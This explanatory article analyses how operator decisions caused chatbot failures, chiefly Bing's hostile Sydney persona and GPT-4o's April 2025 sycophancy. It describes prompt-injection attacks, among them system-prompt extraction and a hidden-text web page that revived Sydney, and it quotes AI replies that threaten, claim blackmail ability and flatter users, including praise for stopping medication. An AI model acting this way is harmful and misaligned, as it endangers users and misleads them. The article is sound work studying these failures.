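# AI failures caused by product, prompt and feedback decisions

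## What parts of a chatbot product can make it fail?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Grok or Microsoft's Copilot is a product built around a language model, a program that generates text one word at a time. Besides choosing the model, the company that runs the product, its operator, writes standing instructions, decides what stored or fetched text the model receives, sets limits on conversations, collects users' ratings and picks release dates. Some of the best-known chatbot failures came soon after such decisions.

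In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X after a change to its instructions. People have blamed companion chatbots, which users treat as friends, partners or confidants, for harms including delusions and suicides after long conversations. OpenAI reports that a court has combined several mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

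Did each of these failures come from the company's decisions, from what the model had already learned, or from both? Could anyone have found them beforehand by studying the model alone?

### One message, from keyboard to screen

Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe chatbot and a customer types "What should I cook?". The supermarket's software also sends the model the instruction "provide healthy recipes". This instruction is a system prompt, which is text from the operator that the model receives before the user's message. The customer gets a recipe for lentil salad but doesn't see the instruction that led to it. The question and the instruction both come from *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on how system prompts bias a model's answers.

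Commercial system prompts can run to thousands of words. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, the company opens every conversation in its apps with a system prompt, which it revises from time to time. The revisions do not apply to the API, through which outside developers send text to the model directly. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorts the words of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by function. About 58 per cent of the words covered tools and procedures, and about 5 per cent covered safety policy. These figures are rough because most of the texts are leaks or reconstructions of uncertain fidelity, and the sorting program classified only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly.

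The same study compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, about a third of them on safety. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 9 per cent on safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's notice that it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. If the leaks are accurate, anyone who judges a product by its published prompt sees only a small part of its instructions, with an unusually large share about safety.

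When the operator's text and the user's text conflict, the operator's should normally win. In an example from *Prompt Governance?* (2026), an operator tells the model to avoid content about real public figures, so the model should refuse a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on the document that sets out how its models should behave, calls this ranking the chain of command. Users rank lowest and cannot inspect or change the layers above them, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out. Training only makes a model likely to put the operator's words first, and *Position is Power* cites studies that found the order hard to maintain.

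A chatbot product may also add text from memory or retrieval to the user's question. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses a user's past chats and supplies the relevant parts to new ones, so that someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian dinner suggestions. Depending on the user's plan, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to an OpenAI help page. Retrieval fetches web pages or posts and places them in the model's input. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's explanation, which also says that the company dealt with the problem by adjusting its prompts.

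All of this text then goes into the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. The model computes which words are likely to come next and chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. While the customer chats, only the text given to the model changes, not the weights.

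The answer may still have to pass a filter. Many operators check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies with classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage check for subjects such as self-harm, in which a fast classifier picks out the relevant messages and a slower reasoning model reviews them against a written policy. In some launches this slower check took as much as 16 per cent of the total computing power. The company can rewrite the policy without retraining the reasoning model, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn a new policy from fresh examples.

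The last part is the user interface, which has its own settings. After the problems with Bing, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft also asked users to click a broom icon at the end of each session to clear the earlier text from the model's input.

Four terms distinguish these parts. The *model* is the trained network, defined by its weights. The supermarket and a bank could rent the same model and build different products on it. The *configuration* is everything the operator sets around the model. At the supermarket, that means the healthy-recipes instruction, the note about the vegetarian's diet, the filter and any cap on session length. A *disposition* is a tendency, stored in the weights, to behave a certain way under certain inputs. A model that tends to praise every dish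 a customer proposes would probably praise investment plans just as warmly at the bank. A *persona* is the character the chatbot presents, such as a cheerful chef called Rosa. Her name comes from the prompt, but much of her cheerfulness comes from training.

Users can also disrupt a chatbot's persona. In February 2024, users found they could make Microsoft's Copilot act like a tyrant by mentioning in passing that they didn't like its new name, "SupremacyAGI". Copilot demanded worship and threatened those who refused. Understanding AI reports that Microsoft called the prompt an "exploit" and patched it within days.

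### How ratings turn into the next version

The path from question to answer takes seconds. A second path, from the answer back to the weights, takes weeks or months.

A model first learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of text. The resulting base model is not yet much of an assistant. Given "What's the capital of France?", it might continue with "What's the capital of Germany?", because questions often come in lists. *Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI, this begins with the model learning to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

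The score is the *reward signal*, and in practice a company combines several. OpenAI lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and for whether users like them. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour. Although users never see the weighting, it is therefore a consequential product decision.

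In *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward signal comes from people's preferences. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank different answers to the same prompts. People can't rank everything a model writes during training, so companies commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use it to score the answers. Those scores are based on patterns in what raters chose, not on whether an answer helped the user.

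The preferences can also come from users instead of hired raters. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out, and that it excludes business customers' data by default. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation. Such traces of behaviour are called user signals, and they include actions that nobody intends as a rating, such as sending another message.

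Companies seldom publish how they use these signals, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents the full cycle Meta used for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released a model, logged conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and drew a varied sample. Annotators compared alternative replies, and the team used their comparisons to train reward models, which it then used to train the next chat model. Meta tested the new model in a seven-day A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. It then repeated the cycle, producing 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025.

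The stated goal was engagement, roughly how many people use a product, how often and for how long. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch raised it, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in what the team calls breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The researchers tested five user signals, including a "love" reaction and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy and used only two, continuing and thumbs up, to help select training examples. The annotators' preferences remained the main reward, which partly guarded against chasing clicks, but the annotators too ranked replies by how engaging they were.

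### Three routes from a decision to an output

A company's decision can affect what a user reads by changing the model's input, its weights, or the circumstances in which people use it.

An operator can change a chatbot's answers within minutes, without touching the weights, by editing the system prompt or changing what retrieval and memory supply. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) when xAI rewrote Grok's instructions that July that a new system prompt alters behaviour quickly, without a full update. Two months earlier, at about 3:15 one morning, somebody had changed the Grok bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, as xAI admitted in a statement that VentureBeat printed. The July failure lasted longer. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's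 chronology, in which an update on 7 July mistakenly brought old instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours. NDTV quoted xAI as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That may well be an accurate description of what the company changed that day, but it doesn't explain why this model answered those instructions with praise of Hitler. Only experiments that vary the prompt and the model separately can determine how much each contributed.

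Changing a chatbot's training takes longer than changing its prompt, and the effects are harder to remove. A company might add a reward signal, change the balance between signals or select different conversations to train on. Training then changes the model's weights, and the new behaviour becomes a tendency of the model itself. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Late on a Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, expecting this to reduce the flattery quickly. To remove it, the company had to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours from the Monday. OpenAI was lucky to have a recent version to return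 to, since retraining would have taken longer.

Feature, policy and release decisions determine who encounters a behaviour, for how long, and under what limits. This can be called the exposure route. Microsoft had reported in an earlier post that Bing could become repetitive, or slip into a tone its designers had not intended, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Capping sessions at five turns left the model's tendencies unchanged but removed the conditions under which people were likely to see them. Microsoft had earlier allowed those conditions by letting testers chat for two hours at a stretch. Before launching the April update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway, which exposed ChatGPT's wider user base to that behaviour.

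A product decision and a model disposition can both explain the same failure, though people often treat them as rival explanations. OpenAI's decision to put users' clicks into the reward was a product decision, and it helped create the model's disposition to flatter. Someone who examined only the finished weights could have found the flattery without learning about the reward signal behind it. Such model-centred analysis risks what researchers call the framing trap, which means drawing the boundary of a system so narrowly that it leaves out parts that decide the outcome. Reading only the minutes of the launch meeting would also have been insufficient, because they would not have shown how strongly the new model flattered, or whom.

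Fixes, like failures, can involve both configuration and training. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of suicidal or violent intent, which the product can carry from one chat into a later one. The notes are part of the product's configuration, but OpenAI also trained its models to use them carefully. In internal tests spanning several conversations, the share of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of danger to others. OpenAI did not report how much of the improvement came from the notes and how much from the training.

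## Why did Bing Chat turn hostile in February 2023?

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list the same day. It combined Microsoft's search engine with a chatbot that could run web searches on its own. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released publicly. On 17 February, after the chatbot had insulted and threatened some testers, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

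### Ten days of testing

The chatbot's instructions leaked first, on 8 February, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a prompt injection (a message designed to make a model ignore its operator's rules) to get it to print what looked like its system prompt. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got nearly the same text by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. The text included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to reveal it.

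Strange conversations soon followed, and *Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects several. One user asked where the second Avatar film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because it was still 2022, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Eventually it displayed a button reading "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior". When von Hagen asked what Bing knew about him, it described him as a potential threat and added, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

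Bing Chat also threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar in a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published on 16 February, describes the best-known case, a two-hour chat from two nights earlier. The chat began politely, and the chatbot declined to show its rules. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality, and asked the chatbot to describe its own as unfiltered as possible. Its answer included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". When he pressed for its most extreme wishes,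 it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. A safety filter appeared to delete that message after Roose had seen it. About an hour into the chat, the chatbot declared its love for him, and no filter stopped it from discussing his marriage for much of the next hour.

### Microsoft's explanation and the 71 per cent

In its review of the first week, Microsoft gave two reasons for the bad replies it had seen in sessions of 15 or more questions. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never run into the second problem because it took a lot of prompting. It also acknowledged that people were using chat for "social entertainment", a use it had not fully envisioned.

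Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, gave a more technical explanation on Twitter. A chat model receives the conversation as one long text, with tags marking who wrote each part. In long chats, he wrote, the model failed to distinguish who had said what and continued the existing pattern, so an argument led to more argument. If a user had been rude for several turns, the model might start writing the user's next message. Most people stopped after one to three turns, and the team had noticed the problem only recently.

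Microsoft's review also reported that 71 per cent of testers' ratings of the AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up. That figure is compatible with everything Roose and von Hagen saw. Suppose 71 per cent of ordinary answers get a thumbs-up, one answer in a thousand is a threat, and every threat gets a thumbs-down. The approval rate would fall only from 71 to 70.93 per cent, too little for anyone to notice, but a million answers would contain a thousand threats. A thumbs-down also counts the same whether the chatbot got a football score wrong or threatened to ruin somebody. Because long chats were rare, most ratings came from the short searches that the product handled well. Microsoft would have learned far more about this problem by separately counting the worst replies in long sessions.

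### Did the instructions cause it?

The leaked instructions included a line that responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison wondered whether that line explained the chatbot's strange behavior. It may have encouraged a chattier style, but the text contained no instruction to make threats, and the next line was an instruction to avoid being controversial.

The hostile replies did draw on the instructions, though. In its answer to von Hagen, the chatbot called its rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the leaked text. It then offered to do harmful tasks with a disclaimer or in a similar but harmless form, which closely follows the document's safety section. So the prompt seems to have supplied the rules the chatbot defended and some of the wording it used to defend them, but the menace must have come from somewhere else.

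This reading depends on the leaked instructions being real. *Sydney (Microsoft)* records that Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's communications director, told The Verge on 14 February that Liu's attack worked and the instructions were genuine. Several people had also extracted effectively the same text by different methods.

It is still disputed whether the leaked prompt is complete and whether some longer versions are authentic. Parakhin wrote that the real prompt would include sample exchanges, which the circulating text lacked. One user later extracted something that looked like such a sample. Some leaks also listed commands for editing the model itself, but the product almost certainly didn't have that ability, so the model probably made them up. One tester found that the rules Bing printed changed after Microsoft updated it, which suggests that the model was reading a live prompt rather than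 reciting text memorised in training. The core rules are therefore well supported, but nobody outside Microsoft can say what is missing from them.

### Long chats and articles about Sydney

Roose's transcript fits Microsoft's threshold, since the "I want to be alive" passage answered his 16th message. But that message also asked the chatbot to speak as its shadow self, so it is unclear from the transcript how much of the reply was due to the conversation's length and how much to the request. Near the end, when Roose asked for help buying a garden rake, the chatbot gave sensible advice with links, then made more declarations of love. If the model had merely lost track of the question, it should have had trouble with the rake request too.

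Von Hagen's exchange is stronger evidence that conversation length doesn't fully explain the hostility. The threat came in reply to a single question, and the reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked instructions reserved for the beginning of a conversation. Before answering, the chatbot searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned his recent tweet about its rules. His question had also set those rules against his safety, which practically invited a reply about conflict.

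Other cases followed the same pattern. On 13 February a Reddit user reported that the chatbot turned hostile when he had it look up articles about Liu's attack, and the technology site Ars Technica reproduced the behaviour. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* reports that the chatbot then called the site's reporter, Benj Edwards, "the culprit and the enemy". Mowshowitz's *AI #1* lists a conversation in which the chatbot called someone who had written a prompt injection its enemy, and then called the user who had asked about him an enemy too. When someone gave it a link to Willison's collection, it replied that Willison had invented the conversations.

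Retrieval could feed reports of the chatbot's behaviour back to it. After an odd reply appeared in a screenshot or news story, the search engine indexed the story, and the software added it to the model's input when someone next asked about Sydney. The model then had to continue a text in which its instructions named it Sydney and the press described Sydney as unhinged. This could strengthen the persona without any change to the weights. Retrieval is unlikely to have created the persona, because similar complaints from India date from November 2022, before there was any press coverage to retrieve.

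### Did Microsoft skip a stage of training?

ChatGPT had been public since the end of November and had produced nothing like this range of outbursts. Willison guessed on 15 February that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of RLHF, the training on human preferences that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, who keeps a *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* of work on the episode, developed a fuller hypothesis, arguing that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 from OpenAI and hurriedly trained it to imitate sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF.

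Imitation training shows a model examples of good conversations but gives it little training in recovering from bad ones. Each strange reply becomes part of the input for the next, so errors accumulate. RLHF scores the replies the model itself writes, including bad ones, so it can directly discourage insults, repetition and professions of love. Branwen thought this difference explained why ChatGPT tended to return to its normal manner after an odd turn, while Sydney drifted further away.

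Later evidence confirmed some of this. Microsoft acknowledged in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, as Branwen had guessed. Dotan and Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained further. This supports the claim that the model was unfinished, but doesn't show that the missing training was RLHF.

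The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the product, gave a detailed talk at the launch about fine-tuning, filters and simulated conversations, but never mentioned RLHF. She might well have left it out for a general audience, and she said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI on the fine-tuning. In early March, Parakhin said that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a hint that the launch model had not been trained with RLHF, but it could equally mean that Microsoft had been using RLHF from the start.

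There is also good reason to doubt that the lack of RLHF was the deciding factor. Two earlier models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA as of early 2022, had no RLHF either, and they did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Microsoft may instead have had poor training dialogues, and better ones might have produced a tolerable chatbot by imitation alone. It is also uncertain whether Microsoft was in a hurry. It released Bing Chat less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, but it had first seen the new model the previous summer. Branwen considers his hypothesis confirmed, but the evidence makes an undertrained model likely and the complete absence of RLHF only plausible.

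### A character from the internet

Roose suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction novels in which an AI seduces a human. Willison thought it had absorbed too much "schlocky science fiction". The model's training text would have included stories about rebellious machines and many quarrels between strangers, and a language model can continue any of them. Branwen suggested that the emojis and wheedling tone could have come from training on the years of small talk Microsoft had from its older chatbots.

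The replies do resemble fiction. In one exchange attributed to the Indian tests, the chatbot wrote that its creator was on a secret mission to save the world and that it needed "to transcend". People who approached it in different ways also got similarly wounded, defensive replies, which suggests a tendency in the model rather than a series of accidents. But ChatGPT's model had also learned from internet text, and its users mostly met a bland assistant. Training on web text can explain where the hostile character came from, but not why it appeared in Bing Chat and not in ChatGPT.

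In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Roose. Meta had trained that model after Sydney's transcripts had spread across the web. The demonstration shows that a model can learn a specific chatbot's character from online text, but it isn't evidence that Bing's model had done so in 2023, when Sydney was not yet famous.

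The four explanations are largely compatible. Training on internet text probably enabled the model to play a hostile character, and Microsoft's post-training, whatever it consisted of, did too little to suppress it. The prompt gave the model a secret name and rules to guard, while provocative questions, long arguments and search results triggered the hostility. The evidence for these triggers is the strongest, because outsiders could try them and publish the replies. The evidence about training consists mainly of a news report and inferences from what Microsoft's staff said or left out.

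### The warnings before launch

*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on a Microsoft support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Gupta wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added "You are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but they look very much like those that testers published three months later.

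Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that codename in India since late 2020, using earlier models, but did not say which model Gupta had used. *Sydney (Microsoft)* dates the first Indian tests using an early GPT-4 to the winter of 2022, so the complaint could be about either the launch model or a predecessor. If it was a predecessor, that would shift suspicion from GPT-4 to something Microsoft carried over between versions, such as its training dialogues.

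The complaint does not seem to have reached the people who needed it. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum asked whether the matter had anything to do with Bing. In February Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that the team's review had missed some complaints. He said the team had focused on accuracy, security and the standard categories of harmful content, and that this problem surprised them.

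In another Microsoft test, Bird's group had the model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing and used automatic labelling to find the failures. Parakhin later conceded that this simulated user was less creative than real ones and "very nice by default". The test was probably good at finding answers to dangerous requests, such as help with planning an attack, but it did not cover sulking, jealousy or hour-long arguments about the date.

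Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right about the lab, but Gupta's post suggests that the trial in India had already revealed them. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to move more slowly because it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses", according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. These sources were anonymous, and people at OpenAI had a reason to present themselves as the careful party, since Microsoft was both a partner and a competitor, but the reported warning described the failure fairly precisely.

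In a 2025 article on Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indian tests had gone ahead without the board's knowledge. *Sydney (Microsoft)*, which cites the article, lists this among the board's reasons for dismissing him in November 2023.

### What the turn cap fixed

The five-turn cap of 17 February kept chats short, so nobody could spend two hours steering the model towards a shadow self, and quarrels had little time to escalate. Parakhin called an early version of the limit "not the best way—just the fastest". The cap also kept ordinary users from asking many follow-up questions, and some declared the product useless.

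A cap could not prevent a threat in the first reply, such as the one von Hagen received, so Microsoft added a second measure. When users asked the chatbot about Sydney or its own feelings, it now answered that it preferred not to continue the conversation, as Mollman reports. Microsoft also changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. These steps made the hostile persona much harder to reach within days, and retraining the model could hardly have worked that quickly.

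By June Microsoft had relaxed the limits to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, and the hostile conversations of February did not return on the same scale. The model may have improved, since the modes introduced in March used different models. But those modes also used different prompts, and the ban on certain subjects may have helped too.

The old behaviour could still resurface. In spring 2023 the developer Cristiano Giardina built a web page called "Bring Sydney Back", which contained instructions in an invisible font colour. When a visitor opened Bing's chat in the browser's sidebar, the chatbot read the hidden text with the rest of the page, and the Sydney persona returned. The "SupremacyAGI" outbursts of February 2024 also reminded many users of Sydney, although Microsoft had by then renamed the product Copilot and revised it repeatedly. According to a user's post that *Sydney (Microsoft)*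 cites, people could still reach the original model through Copilot's "Creative" mode until Microsoft removed that option on 6 August 2024, almost 18 months after the cap.

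## How did GPT-4o come to flatter its users in April 2025?

GPT-4o had been running in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already revised its personality several times. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing another update, which reached all users the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

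### Five days in April

Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reports that a Reddit user described how the chatbot had called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "viral gold" and suggested putting $30,000 into it. More worryingly, a screenshot in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) seems to show ChatGPT telling a user that it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication.

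Some people deliberately baited the chatbot. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Such screenshots show that the model could flatter absurdly, but not how often it did so with ordinary users, and OpenAI never gave a rate.

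On Sunday 27 April, Altman admitted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday, spreading it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day.

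### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the flattery when they were combined.

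The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that seem harmless can combine in this way. Someone proposes the cereal cafe, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and the thumbs signal for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. Three changes are then proposed, each taking five percentage points from the primary signal's share. Any one of them alone leaves the frank answer ahead, at 0.675 to 0.60, so an engineer who tested each change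 separately would find nothing wrong. All three together reduce the share to 65 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.625.

OpenAI's engineers often test many minor adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it, so only the final evaluation can reveal an unexpected effect of the combination.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish enough detail to confirm it. It did not disclose how much weight the thumbs signal had received, what the primary signal measured, or how far the primary signal's influence had fallen. It also did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It did not explain how fresher data could have made the model more flattering.

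For Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, the teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. This account agrees with OpenAI's about the direction of the error but attributes it to a single cause. The clicks very likely contributed, but how much is still unknown.

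Before the April update gave users' approval more influence through their clicks, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on their preferences. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, reproduces passages from a Wall Street Journal article about this earlier method, which staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

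### Why the company released it

OpenAI checked each new model in several ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company called "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

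Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then tested these on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. By then, the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the measure, saying that people return to a product they find useful.

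OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the model, whereas the reporting describes the return rate only as a way of choosing among finished versions. A company can therefore favour engagement without including it in the reward signal. If it trains ten versions and releases the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever made them return, which could be better answers or more praise.

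The evidence was also circular, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up clicks and included them among the measures it used to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would do well on such a test because of that flattery. The good result showed that users in the trial liked the answers, but it could not show whether the answers were good.

Only the vibe check gave a different result. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member told the newspaper that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, the company acknowledges that it had long been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o, but says that nobody explicitly flagged the problem during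 hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

These accounts may be compatible, since staff can discuss a problem on Slack without recording a formal objection. But they suggest different remedies. OpenAI lacked a way to detect flattery if the testers had only a vague unease, or lacked a rule letting them stop a release if they had already named the problem. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

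Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the company's. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler argues that OpenAI should have had such tests, but also asks what they would have shown. A poor score would at least have supported the testers' unease with a measurement that OpenAI could consider alongside the A/B results.

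### The line about matching the user's vibe

For a short time, the system prompt seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompts from before and after the Sunday patch, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) set them side by side.

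The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". People understandably suspected the old line, since a model that matches the vibe of a user excited about a bad idea will sound enthusiastic too.

Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that others had found it in much older versions of the prompt. An instruction that was there before the flattery increased cannot explain the increase by itself. OpenAI also spent the next day replacing the model after it had the new prompt in place by Sunday night, which would have made little sense if the prompt had been the whole problem.

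The old line could still have made matters worse. A model that training had pushed towards praise might have taken "match the user's vibe" as a reason to praise more, while its predecessor merely became chattier. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the same questions to the March and April models under both prompts and counting the flattering answers. Neither of its explanations includes such a comparison, or any measurement of how much the patch helped. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a Reddit question session that system prompts were too blunt a tool for behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI was relying more on training for that.

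### What the rollback restored

OpenAI said that the restored model, a late-March version known internally as GG, was more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. Altman's post had blamed the last couple of updates. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same weights determine a model's skills and its manner, so the company could not restore an older personality without losing newer abilities.

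Other signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. ChatGPT already tended to flatter users, and the April update made this obvious enough for the public to ridicule. After the rollback, a less obvious form of the flattery remained in the default model until August.

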